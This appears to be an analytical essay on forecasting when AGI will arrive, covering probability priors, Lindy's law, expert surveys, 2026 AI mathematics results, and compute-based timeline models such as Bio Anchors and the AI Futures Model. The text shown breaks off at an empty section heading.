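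Researchers usually date the start of AI as a field to 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year. The chance of no AGI in the next 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. The rule therefore gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

In 1956, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting months instead of years as trials would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. A sensible forecast should not depend on such an arbitrary choice.

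### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy replaces Laplace's starting assumption with a lower chance of success. Its definition of AGI is stricter than the usual one: AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The forecaster chooses when to start counting, what counts as a trial, and two further numbers. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance that the first trial succeeds. The number of virtual successes, v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds that initial view. After n failures, the estimated chance for the next trial is

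E(p) = 1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson's central choice is N = 300 and v = 1. The 64 failures up to 2020 lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because a forecaster who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. With v = 1, the chance of no success in the next t trials is (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + t). For the 16 years to 2036 this is 363/379, so the chance of AGI in that period is 4%.

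The first-trial probability affects this result more than any other input. Davidson chose it by comparing AGI with other hard problems. In a list of 11 successful projects in science and technology, the median time to success was 75 years. Because the list leaves out failed projects, Davidson adjusted for them and suggested a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/300. Bergal's figure for conjectures gives 1/170, but Davidson considered it the least informative comparison. Plausible values from 1/1,000 to 1/100 give a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036.

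The choice of trial matters too. These are the chances of AGI by 2036:

| What counts as one trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in all researcher-years so far | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run so far | 2% | 15% | 25% |

Counting researcher effort doubles the central estimate because AI research has grown unusually fast. Davidson assumed that AI researcher-years grew about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% in a typical field, so one year of AI research contained as many 1% increases as about 2.5 years in a typical field. The 64 past years count as 160 and the 16 future years as 40, so the chance of AGI in those 16 years is 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%.

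Compute grows faster still, but the result depends on future budgets. Davidson averaged two scenarios for the most expensive training run by 2036, one costing $100 million and the other $100 billion. Under Davidson's assumption about chip prices, the $100 million scenario implies a run of about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2036. Training Grok 4 took nearly that much in 2025. Recent compute growth of 5-fold a year produces about 160 trials annually. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold, it would produce about 40.

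Davidson combined the three kinds of trial, allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) summarizes the chance as reaching 10% around 2044 and 50% only after 2100.

These figures deliberately ignore how capable AI has become. They rely only on the field's budgets and staff numbers since 1956 and the fact that nobody has yet built AGI. Davidson meant them as a starting point, to be adjusted for other evidence. Today's systems provide a great deal of it, so 8% is a poor estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036.

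### Estimating the fraction already found

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, published a list of the insights behind current AI, going back to Han-dynasty China. The group's timeline model treats AI progress as an accumulation of insights that raise capability without using more resources. The forecaster guesses what fraction of the insights needed for AGI have already been found, and the model uses the past rate of discovery to estimate when the rest will be. Davidson's model doesn't require such a guess, and Epoch AI notes that it would be the wrong model to use if forecasters knew what fraction of the progress has already been made.

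Some simple algebra shows how much depends on the fraction. If people found a fraction f of the insights in T years and the pace stays constant, the rest will take T(1 − f)/f years. Over the 70 years since 1956, the results are:

| Fraction already found | Further years needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 70 |
| 80% | 18 |
| 90% | 8 |
| 95% | 4 |

The length of the list does not appear in the formula. Splitting every insight into two smaller ones would double the number found, the number remaining and the yearly rate of discovery, so the date would stay the same. Even with a longer list, we would still need to know what fraction of the insights have been found, and nobody can measure that without knowing what AGI requires.

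The estimate also depends on when the count starts. If it starts in Han-dynasty China, about 2,000 years ago, and half of the insights have been found, the other half would take another 2,000 years at the same average pace. A forecaster has to use the pace of recent decades instead, but a list made today is likely to miss recent insights, because people often take years to recognise a good idea. The recent pace may therefore look slower than it is.

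### Lindy's law and new paradigms

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander argues that AGI could arrive soon even if it needs a new paradigm. He is responding to a common argument for long timelines, which holds that large language models cannot become AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm and must be far away.

The argument uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If s years have passed since the last new paradigm, the chance that the next one takes more than another t years is

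s/(s + t)

The median further wait is s, and there is a 25% chance that the wait is no longer than s/3. Alexander asks when to expect an advance as important as the transformer, which is nine years old, or as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010:

| Comparable advance | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 95% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 171 years |
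| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 304 years |

With a constant, known rate of discovery and a median of nine years, there would be a 95% chance of discovery within 39 years. Under Lindy's law, the same median gives a 95% chance within 171 years, because the rate is unknown and the tail is therefore much longer. The formula follows from treating all rates as equally likely at first and then observing s years without a discovery, which is Laplace's rule in continuous time. The Median Group's method leads to the same formula if the forecaster treats every value of f, the fraction of the insights already found, as equally likely.

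Alexander expects little delay between the discovery and its full use. ChatGPT arrived five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the computing power to train a promising new system at large scale, and many untested proposals to try if progress with language models stalls. The delay could still be long, since backpropagation and convolutional networks both took well over a decade to become widely used.

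The argument refutes the claim that AGI must be far off if it needs a new paradigm. It does not show a 25% chance of AGI within three years, because the new paradigm might not be enough. If AGI needs two advances as important as the transformer, one after the other, the same assumptions give a 25% chance of having both within nine years and a median wait of 22 years.

### Which discoveries to count

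Lindy's law uses only the date of the latest discovery, so the forecast depends on which discoveries qualify. The list in Astral Codex Ten also includes chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and reasoning models (2024). The median wait for the next comparable advance falls to four years if the chatbots qualify and to two if reasoning models do. It is 59 years if the latest discovery that qualifies is the multi-layer network of 1967. People who disagree about whether AGI needs an advance as important as reasoning models or one as important as deep learning can therefore reach very different dates with the same formula.

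With a longer record, the estimate depends less on a single date. Suppose that deep learning and the transformer are the only major advances since 1967, or two in 59 years. Averaging over the unknown rate in the same way gives a chance of (59/(59 + t))³ that the next one takes more than t years. The median is 15 years instead of nine, and the 25% point is six years instead of three. But this calculation gives the 1970s, when few people worked on neural networks, as much weight as the 2020s.

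Forecasters may also have the wrong date for the latest discovery. If someone published the next paradigm in 2024 and nobody has recognised it yet, the search is over and only development remains. Alexander in effect raises this possibility when he suggests that useful proposals already exist.

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy includes a version in which AGI has several parts, each with its own unknown chance of success. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. It rises because Davidson keeps the chance of AGI within the first century at 25%, and a project with many parts is unlikely to succeed in its early decades, so more of that 25% falls in later ones. In the table at the start of this section, more missing ideas mean a longer wait because the table assumes that a particular number are still missing, which Davidson does not.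 Evidence that several parts are still missing would lower Davidson's estimate.

### Harder ideas and more researchers

Ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Alexander answers that fields also attract more researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. Because AI research has grown so quickly and AI itself will increasingly contribute to it, Alexander treats the waiting times estimated with Lindy's law as upper bounds.

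Davidson's researcher-year trials quantify the same balance. Each 1% increase in total past effort has the same chance of success, so later discoveries need more work. The number of trials a year stays constant while the number of researchers grows at a steady percentage, but falls if that growth stops. After steady annual growth of 11%, total past effort equals about ten years of work at the current level, so if the workforce then stayed constant, the rate of discovery would halve in about ten years.

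For a missing idea with an initial discovery rate of 0.15 per year, this slowdown raises the median wait only from 4.6 to 5.9 years, but it raises the 95th percentile from 20 to 67 years. Diminishing returns therefore matter much more to someone who thinks AGI is several ideas away than to someone who expects one more idea to be enough.

### What happened when AI joined mathematics

Alexander's upper bound assumes that more research effort produces faster discoveries. Mathematics has recently provided a test of this assumption. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mentioned them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of results by AI systems and people working with them. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most solved in a single year was four.

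Within a year, past rates had become almost useless as a guide. A forecaster who relied on the historical rate of 1% a year would have expected half a solution among 100 problems in six months. The actual pace was 64 a year, about 70 times the earlier rate of less than one a year. On 20 November, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem.

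Such counts can mislead if they record when people noticed a solution instead of when someone found it. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier. This matters less for the most discussed problems, whose solutions would rarely go unnoticed.

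Most of the AI solutions were not easy counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. The AI solutions vary in how much they depend on new concepts. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, sees clever new ideas throughout the 372 results that OpenAI released in October. The paper on one of the most important, a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). AGI might need a similar combination of known methods, or something with less precedent.

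OpenAI's release also shows why a jump in research effort may not raise the rate permanently. The company posed about 4,000 problems to a model and released results on 372 of them, or 9%. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of those and special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

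The problems clearly differ in difficulty, so the 9% success rate would not apply to a second attempt. Suppose the model could solve one problem in ten, and each attempt at such a problem had a 90% chance of success. The first round would solve 9% of the problems. A second round with the same model would solve only 1% of the rest. Further progress would then depend on better models, which kept arriving during 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that people are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion".

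A jump like the one in mathematics is less certain in the search for AI algorithms. A conjecture states exactly what a solution must establish, and a computer can often check a proof with little computation. Nobody has an equivalent statement of the missing ideas for AGI, and testing a candidate may take a large training run. The speed-up in mathematics came from both better AI and more of it, so it does not show what extra effort alone would achieve.

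Semi-informative priors can include a jump in research effort, but their results barely reflect how much such a jump could change. If AI systems quickly raised cumulative research effort tenfold, that would add 231 of Davidson's researcher-year trials, as many as 22 years of growth at 11% a year. Those trials would give only about a 10% chance of AGI with the central first-trial probability of 1/300, and about 17% with 1/100. The figures are this low because the model does not treat the existence of AI that can do most of the research as evidence that AGI is close.

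## What researchers say is still missing

Forecasters can't learn from probability models how many ideas AGI still needs, so they also ask AI researchers. Some researchers say that more computing power and steady improvement will be enough, while others expect AGI to need many new ideas.

### What the surveys asked

In the most widely quoted survey, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI, according to TechSpot. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran the survey to accompany a report by 24 experienced researchers, and 475 people answered (AAAI, 2025). Two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students.

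That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 260 chose reasoning and about 150 chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world), so the 76% may describe far fewer than 475 people. Someone who thinks AGI needs one modest addition to today's models would also give the same answer as someone who expects to wait fifty years for new ideas. "Current approaches" might mean only larger language models, or it might include the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. OpenAI had released the first reasoning model only six months before the report appeared in March 2025.

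In a survey of 350 experts by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), 64% said that AI would have to be built in a fundamentally different way, meaning that poorer countries need models that use less energy, data and computing power. That is a separate issue from whether present methods can reach AGI.

Experts surveyed by Müller and Bostrom (2016) ranked some algorithmic approaches as the most likely contributors to human-level AI, followed by computing power and then data. In a 2019 survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, most experts expected unlimited computing power to speed up progress by at least 50%. These results are compatible because a ranking doesn't show how much each input contributes.

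AI Impacts asked researchers a more precise question about how past progress would have changed with less computing power, data, funding, research effort or algorithmic progress. The answers still don't show what share of the progress each input caused. If progress needs all five inputs at once, halving any one could halve progress, and the five losses would add up to 250%.

### From more scale to many new ideas

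Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has said that if you "eyeball the rate at which these capabilities are increasing", it seems AGI will arrive by 2026 or 2027. *AGI, ASI, A\*I*, a collection of such opinions, quotes him along with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who says that "it's hard to know what we need."

Abram Demski gives a fuller argument for short timelines in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. A model that only predicts human text can at best match what people write in large quantities. Training on human preferences raises that limit to people's ability to recognise a good answer. Reasoning models also learn from tasks that a computer can mark, where human judgement no longer sets the limit. Developers made both changes within two years, and Demski expects them to change methods again when the current ones stop working.

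A participant in the debate objected that a new shortcoming appears each time researchers fix one. Demski replied that researchers can always try again when an attempt fails. AI also doesn't have to overcome every weakness before it can help researchers fix the rest.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI to build on today's methods. According to *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断* (2026), a Chinese summary of two interviews from May, he is almost certain that pre-training, human feedback and step-by-step reasoning will be part of AGI. He sees a 50% chance that it also needs one or two breakthroughs, and names continual learning, long-horizon reasoning and memory as the unsolved problems. A model with a limit of a million tokens can hold only about 20 minutes of live video. Hassabis therefore wants something like the brain's hippocampus, which helps people retain what they learn by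 replaying experiences during sleep.

Hassabis thinks artificial general intelligence still needs a breakthrough, but he doesn't expect a long wait. In October he shortened his forecast for its arrival from 3–5 years to 2–3 years, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻. In April he had called computing power the biggest bottleneck.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, once championed scaling, but TIME reported in 2024 that he thought the gains from bigger models had levelled off. Epoch AI found that models later kept improving with little growth in training compute, which partly fits his view. This shows that other improvements were important, but not that larger models had stopped helping.

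In 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP that "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) would not produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). One reason for such doubts, according to the AAAI panel's chapter on embodied AI, is that text leaves out much of the everyday knowledge people take for granted, and a system that only watches video doesn't learn how to act. A system that acts can test its ideas about cause and effect, though the chapter says a body is not strictly necessary for this.

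Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers language models roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton and Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. They argue that the world is far too complex for any agent or simulator to capture, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations.

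Gary Marcus and others want to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules or programs. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tests this combination on ARC-AGI-2. The puzzles, part of a series begun by François Chollet, test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Case and Danger's program has no neural network and scored 13% on the public puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural program that won the previous year's contest, it scored 32% on the contest leaderboard, which they report is better than either alone. The two approaches complement each other when computing power is scarce, but the experiment doesn't show that a frontier model with a large budget needs the symbolic part.

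Benson-Tilsen thinks that AGI needs many algorithmic ideas and that people have found few of them. Evolution found the ones behind human intelligence through an enormous search, with rich feedback on how well each design could learn. In comments on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Benson-Tilsen warns against extrapolating from a list of new abilities. For example, computers could display excellent poems once search engines appeared, but only because people had written them. One commenter replied that evolution is a very inefficient search, so engineers may need far less time to find the same ideas.

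### The missing parts and how to test for them

| Missing part | What a system would have to do | How it might pass without the missing part |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Know an employer's preferences after six months as well as a human video editor would | Developers retrain it specially for that job |
| Sample efficiency | Match current language models with 1/300 of the training data | It learns from the output of an existing model |
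| Long-horizon reasoning | Do a small business's taxes, including chasing missing receipts | Its training included nearly identical tasks |
| Memory | Use one detail from weeks of video in a new task | Someone marks the important details in advance |
| World model | Predict the effects of its own actions in an unfamiliar place | It has practised in a simulation of that place |
| Original concepts | Produce concepts that specialists adopt, as often as a human scientist does | It generates thousands of definitions and people pick out the useful ones |

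The examples of the video editor and the tax return come from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and wrote about his own attempts to use language models for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He found that a model could learn his preferences during a session but lost them when the session ended. He argues that written notes don't solve this, just as nobody could learn the saxophone by reading a previous student's notes.

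Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people and AI differ in degree. People seem to learn on the job by noticing what went well and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt, but it is improving at both. A co-author of the AI 2027 scenario suggested in another reply that developers could retrain a model on its recent work every week, and later every day. Patel also expects companies to release flawed early versions of continual learning. If it arrives this gradually, it will have no clear date even in hindsight.

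The data test is the easiest to quantify. The scaling law fitted to Chinchilla's training data predicts that cutting that data by a factor of 300 would raise the model's loss from 1.97 to 2.50, or to 2.42 with unlimited parameters. By this formula, no amount of computing power could make up for the missing data, so a method that passed the test would be a building block in the strict sense. But the formula assumes that a model sees each passage only once. Demski points to the BabyLM Challenge, where researchers changed the model design and repeated the data to reach roughly GPT-2's level with about as much text as a person encounters.

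Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime. Training Grok 4 took around 1,700 times as much. If an AI system could learn as much as a person from the same data and computation, existing hardware would be enough to make it vastly superhuman. Greenblatt nevertheless expects AI to use far more data and practice to automate AI research before it matches the best human learners. Sample efficiency may therefore be missing but not necessary for AGI.

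The ability to form original concepts is the hardest to test for. In 2023, Benson-Tilsen suggested removing everything related to angular momentum from a model's training data, then checking whether the model could reason about the idea from a few examples. A commenter later predicted that reasoning models would soon manage this. Benson-Tilsen would not have been very surprised, and decided that the test had been poorly specified. Physicists had worked on angular momentum long before anyone defined the cross product now used to express it, so it was unclear which ideas to remove. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis has proposed a similar "Einstein Test", which would check whether a model given only earlier physics could arrive at relativity. It raises the same problem of what to leave out.

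### Earlier doubts and the results of late 2026

AI's progress in mathematics has made several of these doubts outdated. Demski reported that when he asked language models to prove a new theorem, the proofs contained basic logical errors, which were only harder to spot with newer models. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions for the proof checker Lean, as Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Francesca Rossi of IBM, who led the AAAI study, had said that AI "still struggles with fundamental reasoning tasks", according to IBM's *Beyond big models*, but that is no longer true as a general statement.

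AI has also found an algorithm that many computer scientists had assumed could not exist. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time, but *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a faster method. An internal Claude model found the core of that method without human input. The comparison with search engines doesn't fit such a result, because nobody had written down the answer for the model to retrieve.

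The evidence on original concepts is less clear. In 2023, a commenter, Ben Pace, said Benson-Tilsen's view implied that, for the next three years, language models would produce no new concept that became widely used in any field. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed, allowing for borderline cases. The three years ended in July 2026, when the wave of mathematical results had just begun. A proof does not have to introduce a new concept, and a field can take years to adopt one, so it is too early to say whether the later results would have met this standard.

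Demski's argument also predicts this success in mathematics, because a computer can often check the answer. The success is weaker evidence about what AI can do in subjects where checking takes a laboratory. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that AI still had fundamental gaps in forming hypotheses and testing them by experiment in the natural sciences, according to *The Cautious Optimist*, a summary of the discussion.

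Other weaknesses have lasted longer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer correctly every time across repeated tries and slightly different versions of the questions. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text.

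This supports the view that perception and reliability are still problems, though smaller than sceptics suggested in 2025. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it concentrates on weak points. But an agent that takes hundreds of steps can fail because of one inconsistent answer, so even a small error rate could keep it from doing a whole job. The exam also doesn't measure learning over months, so a high score wouldn't answer Patel's main objection.

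### Interests and definitions

Almost everyone quoted here has something at stake. Fortune notes that forecasts of early AGI help AI companies justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. Amodei has said that if Anthropic cannot produce more powerful models, "we've failed deeply as a company". The critics have interests too. Sutskever's start-up had less money and computing power than its rivals when he said that scaling had levelled off, and Sutton's company is developing the kind of learning he considers missing. Academics, who made up most of the AAAI sample, rarely have enough chips to compete on scale.

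These interests are a reason to give more weight to a specific prediction than to general confidence, though they don't make the arguments wrong. *Is AI progress slowing down?* argues that industry leaders have changed their minds about scaling so often that their forecasts deserve little trust, and that these leaders are not much better informed than outsiders. The second claim probably goes too far, because companies see unpublished experiments. OpenAI, for example, had results from its first reasoning model before the public did. Outsiders can't tell how much of a leader's confidence comes from such results.

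Critics often accuse sceptics of changing their criteria whenever AI meets them. Benson-Tilsen replies that developers train models on short tasks that are easy to mark, and people also choose such tasks as tests, so a pass may show less understanding than it seems to. The concern is reasonable, but it makes the view hard to refute unless someone settles in advance what would count against it. Benson-Tilsen has since named three such results: mathematical concepts from AI that interest mathematicians as much as human ones do, insightful science without help, and the 300-fold reduction in data.

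The number of missing parts also depends on the goal. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, including the creativity of great scientists. The usual definition sets a lower standard, which AI might meet without every breakthrough he has in mind. A forecaster who uses the lower standard but otherwise shares Hassabis's judgement should therefore put the chance that AGI needs another breakthrough somewhat below his 50%. Some ideas may matter only after AGI. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists new paradigms among four routes from AGI to superintelligence.

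## How timeline models turn these numbers into dates

Researchers can express much of their disagreement about what AGI still needs as a number, the amount of effective compute AGI will take. A timeline model combines this number with growth rates for computing power and software to calculate when developers will have enough. The earliest models included only hardware growth.

### Forecasts from the brain's computing power

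In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with the number of operations a human brain performs per second. He predicted human-level AI by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on personal computers, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. That year, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029. Since 2001 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given it a 50% chance by 2028. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists these forecasts and calls the method's track record surprisingly good.

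That verdict is relative to what most people at the time would probably have said. Moravec's first date passed without human-level AI, and his second date was 30 years after the first. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates are close to many current forecasts, but neither has arrived.

Greenblatt estimates that a lifetime of human thought takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second over 30 years. A single H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. By this measure, developers have had brain-level hardware since at least 2023, but they have not had software that learns as efficiently as a person. Anyone forecasting from hardware alone has to assume that suitable software will be ready when the hardware is.

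### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020, made two changes. It estimated the compute needed to train a system instead of the speed needed to run one, and it included algorithmic progress. Its target was transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020.
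2. Reduce that requirement each year as algorithms improve.
3. Project the largest training run from trends in chip prices and spending.
4. Find the year in which the largest run meets the requirement.

If growth rates stay constant, the wait depends only on the gap and the yearly growth in effective compute, as in the simple estimates described earlier.

The "anchors" estimate the requirement by comparison with biology. The highest is the total computation performed by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Cotra estimated it from nematode worms alone, because other animals barely change the total. Other anchors start from the human brain and depend on whether a system must learn to plan seconds, weeks or years ahead. Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors and got a median date of around 2050.

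Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) puts the gap between GPT-3 and the compute requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude. Alexander argues that the choice of anchors hardly matters over such a large gap. The highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and using only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans hours to days ahead, gives nearly the same date.

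The cancellation was partly luck, a possibility Alexander acknowledges, and individual anchors do matter. If the compute needed grows in proportion to the planning horizon, extending the horizon from a second to a year adds 7.5 orders of magnitude. At the growth rate Cotra expected, compute would take more than 13 years to grow that much.

### The error in the algorithm term

In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions behind such models with data that Epoch AI had collected since 2020. These are the yearly growth factors as Alexander reports them, with the old figure for training compute found by division:

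| | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Years to cross 12 orders of magnitude | 21.6 | 11.7 |

Counting from 2020, the last row gives dates of about 2042 and 2032. These illustrations assume constant growth and don't reproduce either forecaster's full model.

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices but ignored the growing length of training runs, which accounts for much of their error on compute. Their error on algorithmic progress was bigger. Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have cut the wait from 21.6 years to about 13, while correcting compute alone would have cut it to 17.9.

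Cotra had warned that, of the model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, with a halving about every 32 months, because image classification is a narrow task with a clear benchmark that many researchers can work on directly. Nobody could directly measure progress towards transformative AI, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

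These reasons were plausible but pushed the estimate in the wrong direction. If Cotra had used the 16-month halving time unchanged, the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years. Her adjustment added about three and a half years, and relying on old image classifiers rather than later estimates for language models added another five. Alexander argues that matching AlexNet was an easy target, and researchers had already made the simplest improvements there, while many remained to be made in frontier AI.

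Critics noticed the weakness early. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and gave the algorithm rate as an example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the results were overconfident because the model used single values for algorithmic efficiency and chip prices instead of distributions. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Even a simple range for the algorithm rate would have revealed the problem, since varying it from 1.3-fold to 3-fold would have moved the illustrative date by more than eight years.

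### Adding automated research

Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model for Open Philanthropy kept Cotra's approach to the requirement and added feedback from AI to research. It divides research on software and hardware into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI can perform more of them, which speeds up the growth of effective compute. Davidson guessed that AI able to perform all the tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to perform 20% of them.

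At 3.6-fold growth a year, covering that distance would take about seven years. The model's median was three years because it also includes rising investment and AI's own contribution. A three-year median implies average growth of more than 20-fold a year, which is about twice the measured rate on a log scale.

According to Alexander, modelling the feedback from automation moved Davidson's median for AGI from 2053 to 2043, though the AI Futures Project gives the model's original date as 2040. When Crox corrected the inputs using Epoch AI's growth rates, the date moved to 2030. This 13-year shift was slightly larger than the ten-year shift from modelling automation. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median settings.

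Crox's recalculation corrects the growth rates but doesn't test the anchors' estimate of how much effective compute AGI needs. If that estimate is much too high or too low, the new date could still be wrong by years.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the method. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected new methods to make the calculations irrelevant, because a new paradigm could change how much compute AGI needs too radically for a steady rate of algorithmic progress to describe. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, AGI would probably come sooner, because researchers would have decades to find something better.

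The waiting-time formulas for new paradigms support this last point. In 2020, when the transformer was three years old, Lindy's law would have given a 91% chance of another advance of that importance within 30 years. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, then ten years old, the chance would have been 75%. A forecast that put AGI 30 years away without accounting for new paradigms was therefore probably too late, unless the next paradigm also fell short of AGI.

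Alexander replied that no such paradigm had arrived by early 2026 and that capabilities had followed effective compute fairly predictably. He noted a bend in METR's time-horizon trend around 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but considered it too small to count as a new paradigm. On this account, Yudkowsky was right that AGI would come before 2050, but mainly because deep learning advanced faster than Cotra expected.

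A critic answered that reasoning models were the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. GPT-5's improvement came partly from longer reasoning, which Cotra's calculation leaves out. A commenter defended Cotra, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so it cannot replace growth in training compute for long.

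The critic's broader objection is about how errors combine. If a forecaster multiplies five rough guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. An error that size is tolerable when the answer spans twelve orders of magnitude. But if existing methods cannot reach AGI with any amount of compute, one of the guesses is infinitely wrong, and combining it with the others doesn't help.

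Reasoning models did change the relationship between training compute and capability, which supports the critic's objection, but they didn't make Cotra's method useless. With the measured rate of software progress, the same calculation gives a date in the early 2030s, much closer to what forecasters expected in early 2026 than Cotra's original result. The objection is strongest against the single requirement the calculation depends on, because we can't tell from a growth rate whether a method will stop improving before it reaches AGI.

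### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project replaced the brain with a trend in what AI systems can do. Its model of December 2025 first forecasts an automated coder, AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The original version works as follows:

1. Extend METR's time-horizon trend to a guessed level at which AI could do all the coding, and find the effective compute that corresponds to it.
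2. Project the company's training compute, its compute for experiments and its human staff.
3. Add the coding that AI can do to the coding that people do, and calculate how much this speeds up experiments.
4. Convert the research effort into software efficiency, allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.
5. Multiply software efficiency by training compute, update the abilities of the AI, and repeat.

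The model's next milestone after the automated coder is a superhuman AI researcher, which can replace all the human researchers as well. The speed of this step depends heavily on research taste. The model also gives rough dates for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher standard than the usual definition of AGI.

In most simulations, software supplies more than half of the progress towards AGI. Faster coding helps less and less as researchers run short of compute for experiments, so an intelligence explosion depends mainly on better research taste. With median settings, if only taste improved, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last, which is equivalent to r being below 1. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

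### How sensitive the dates are

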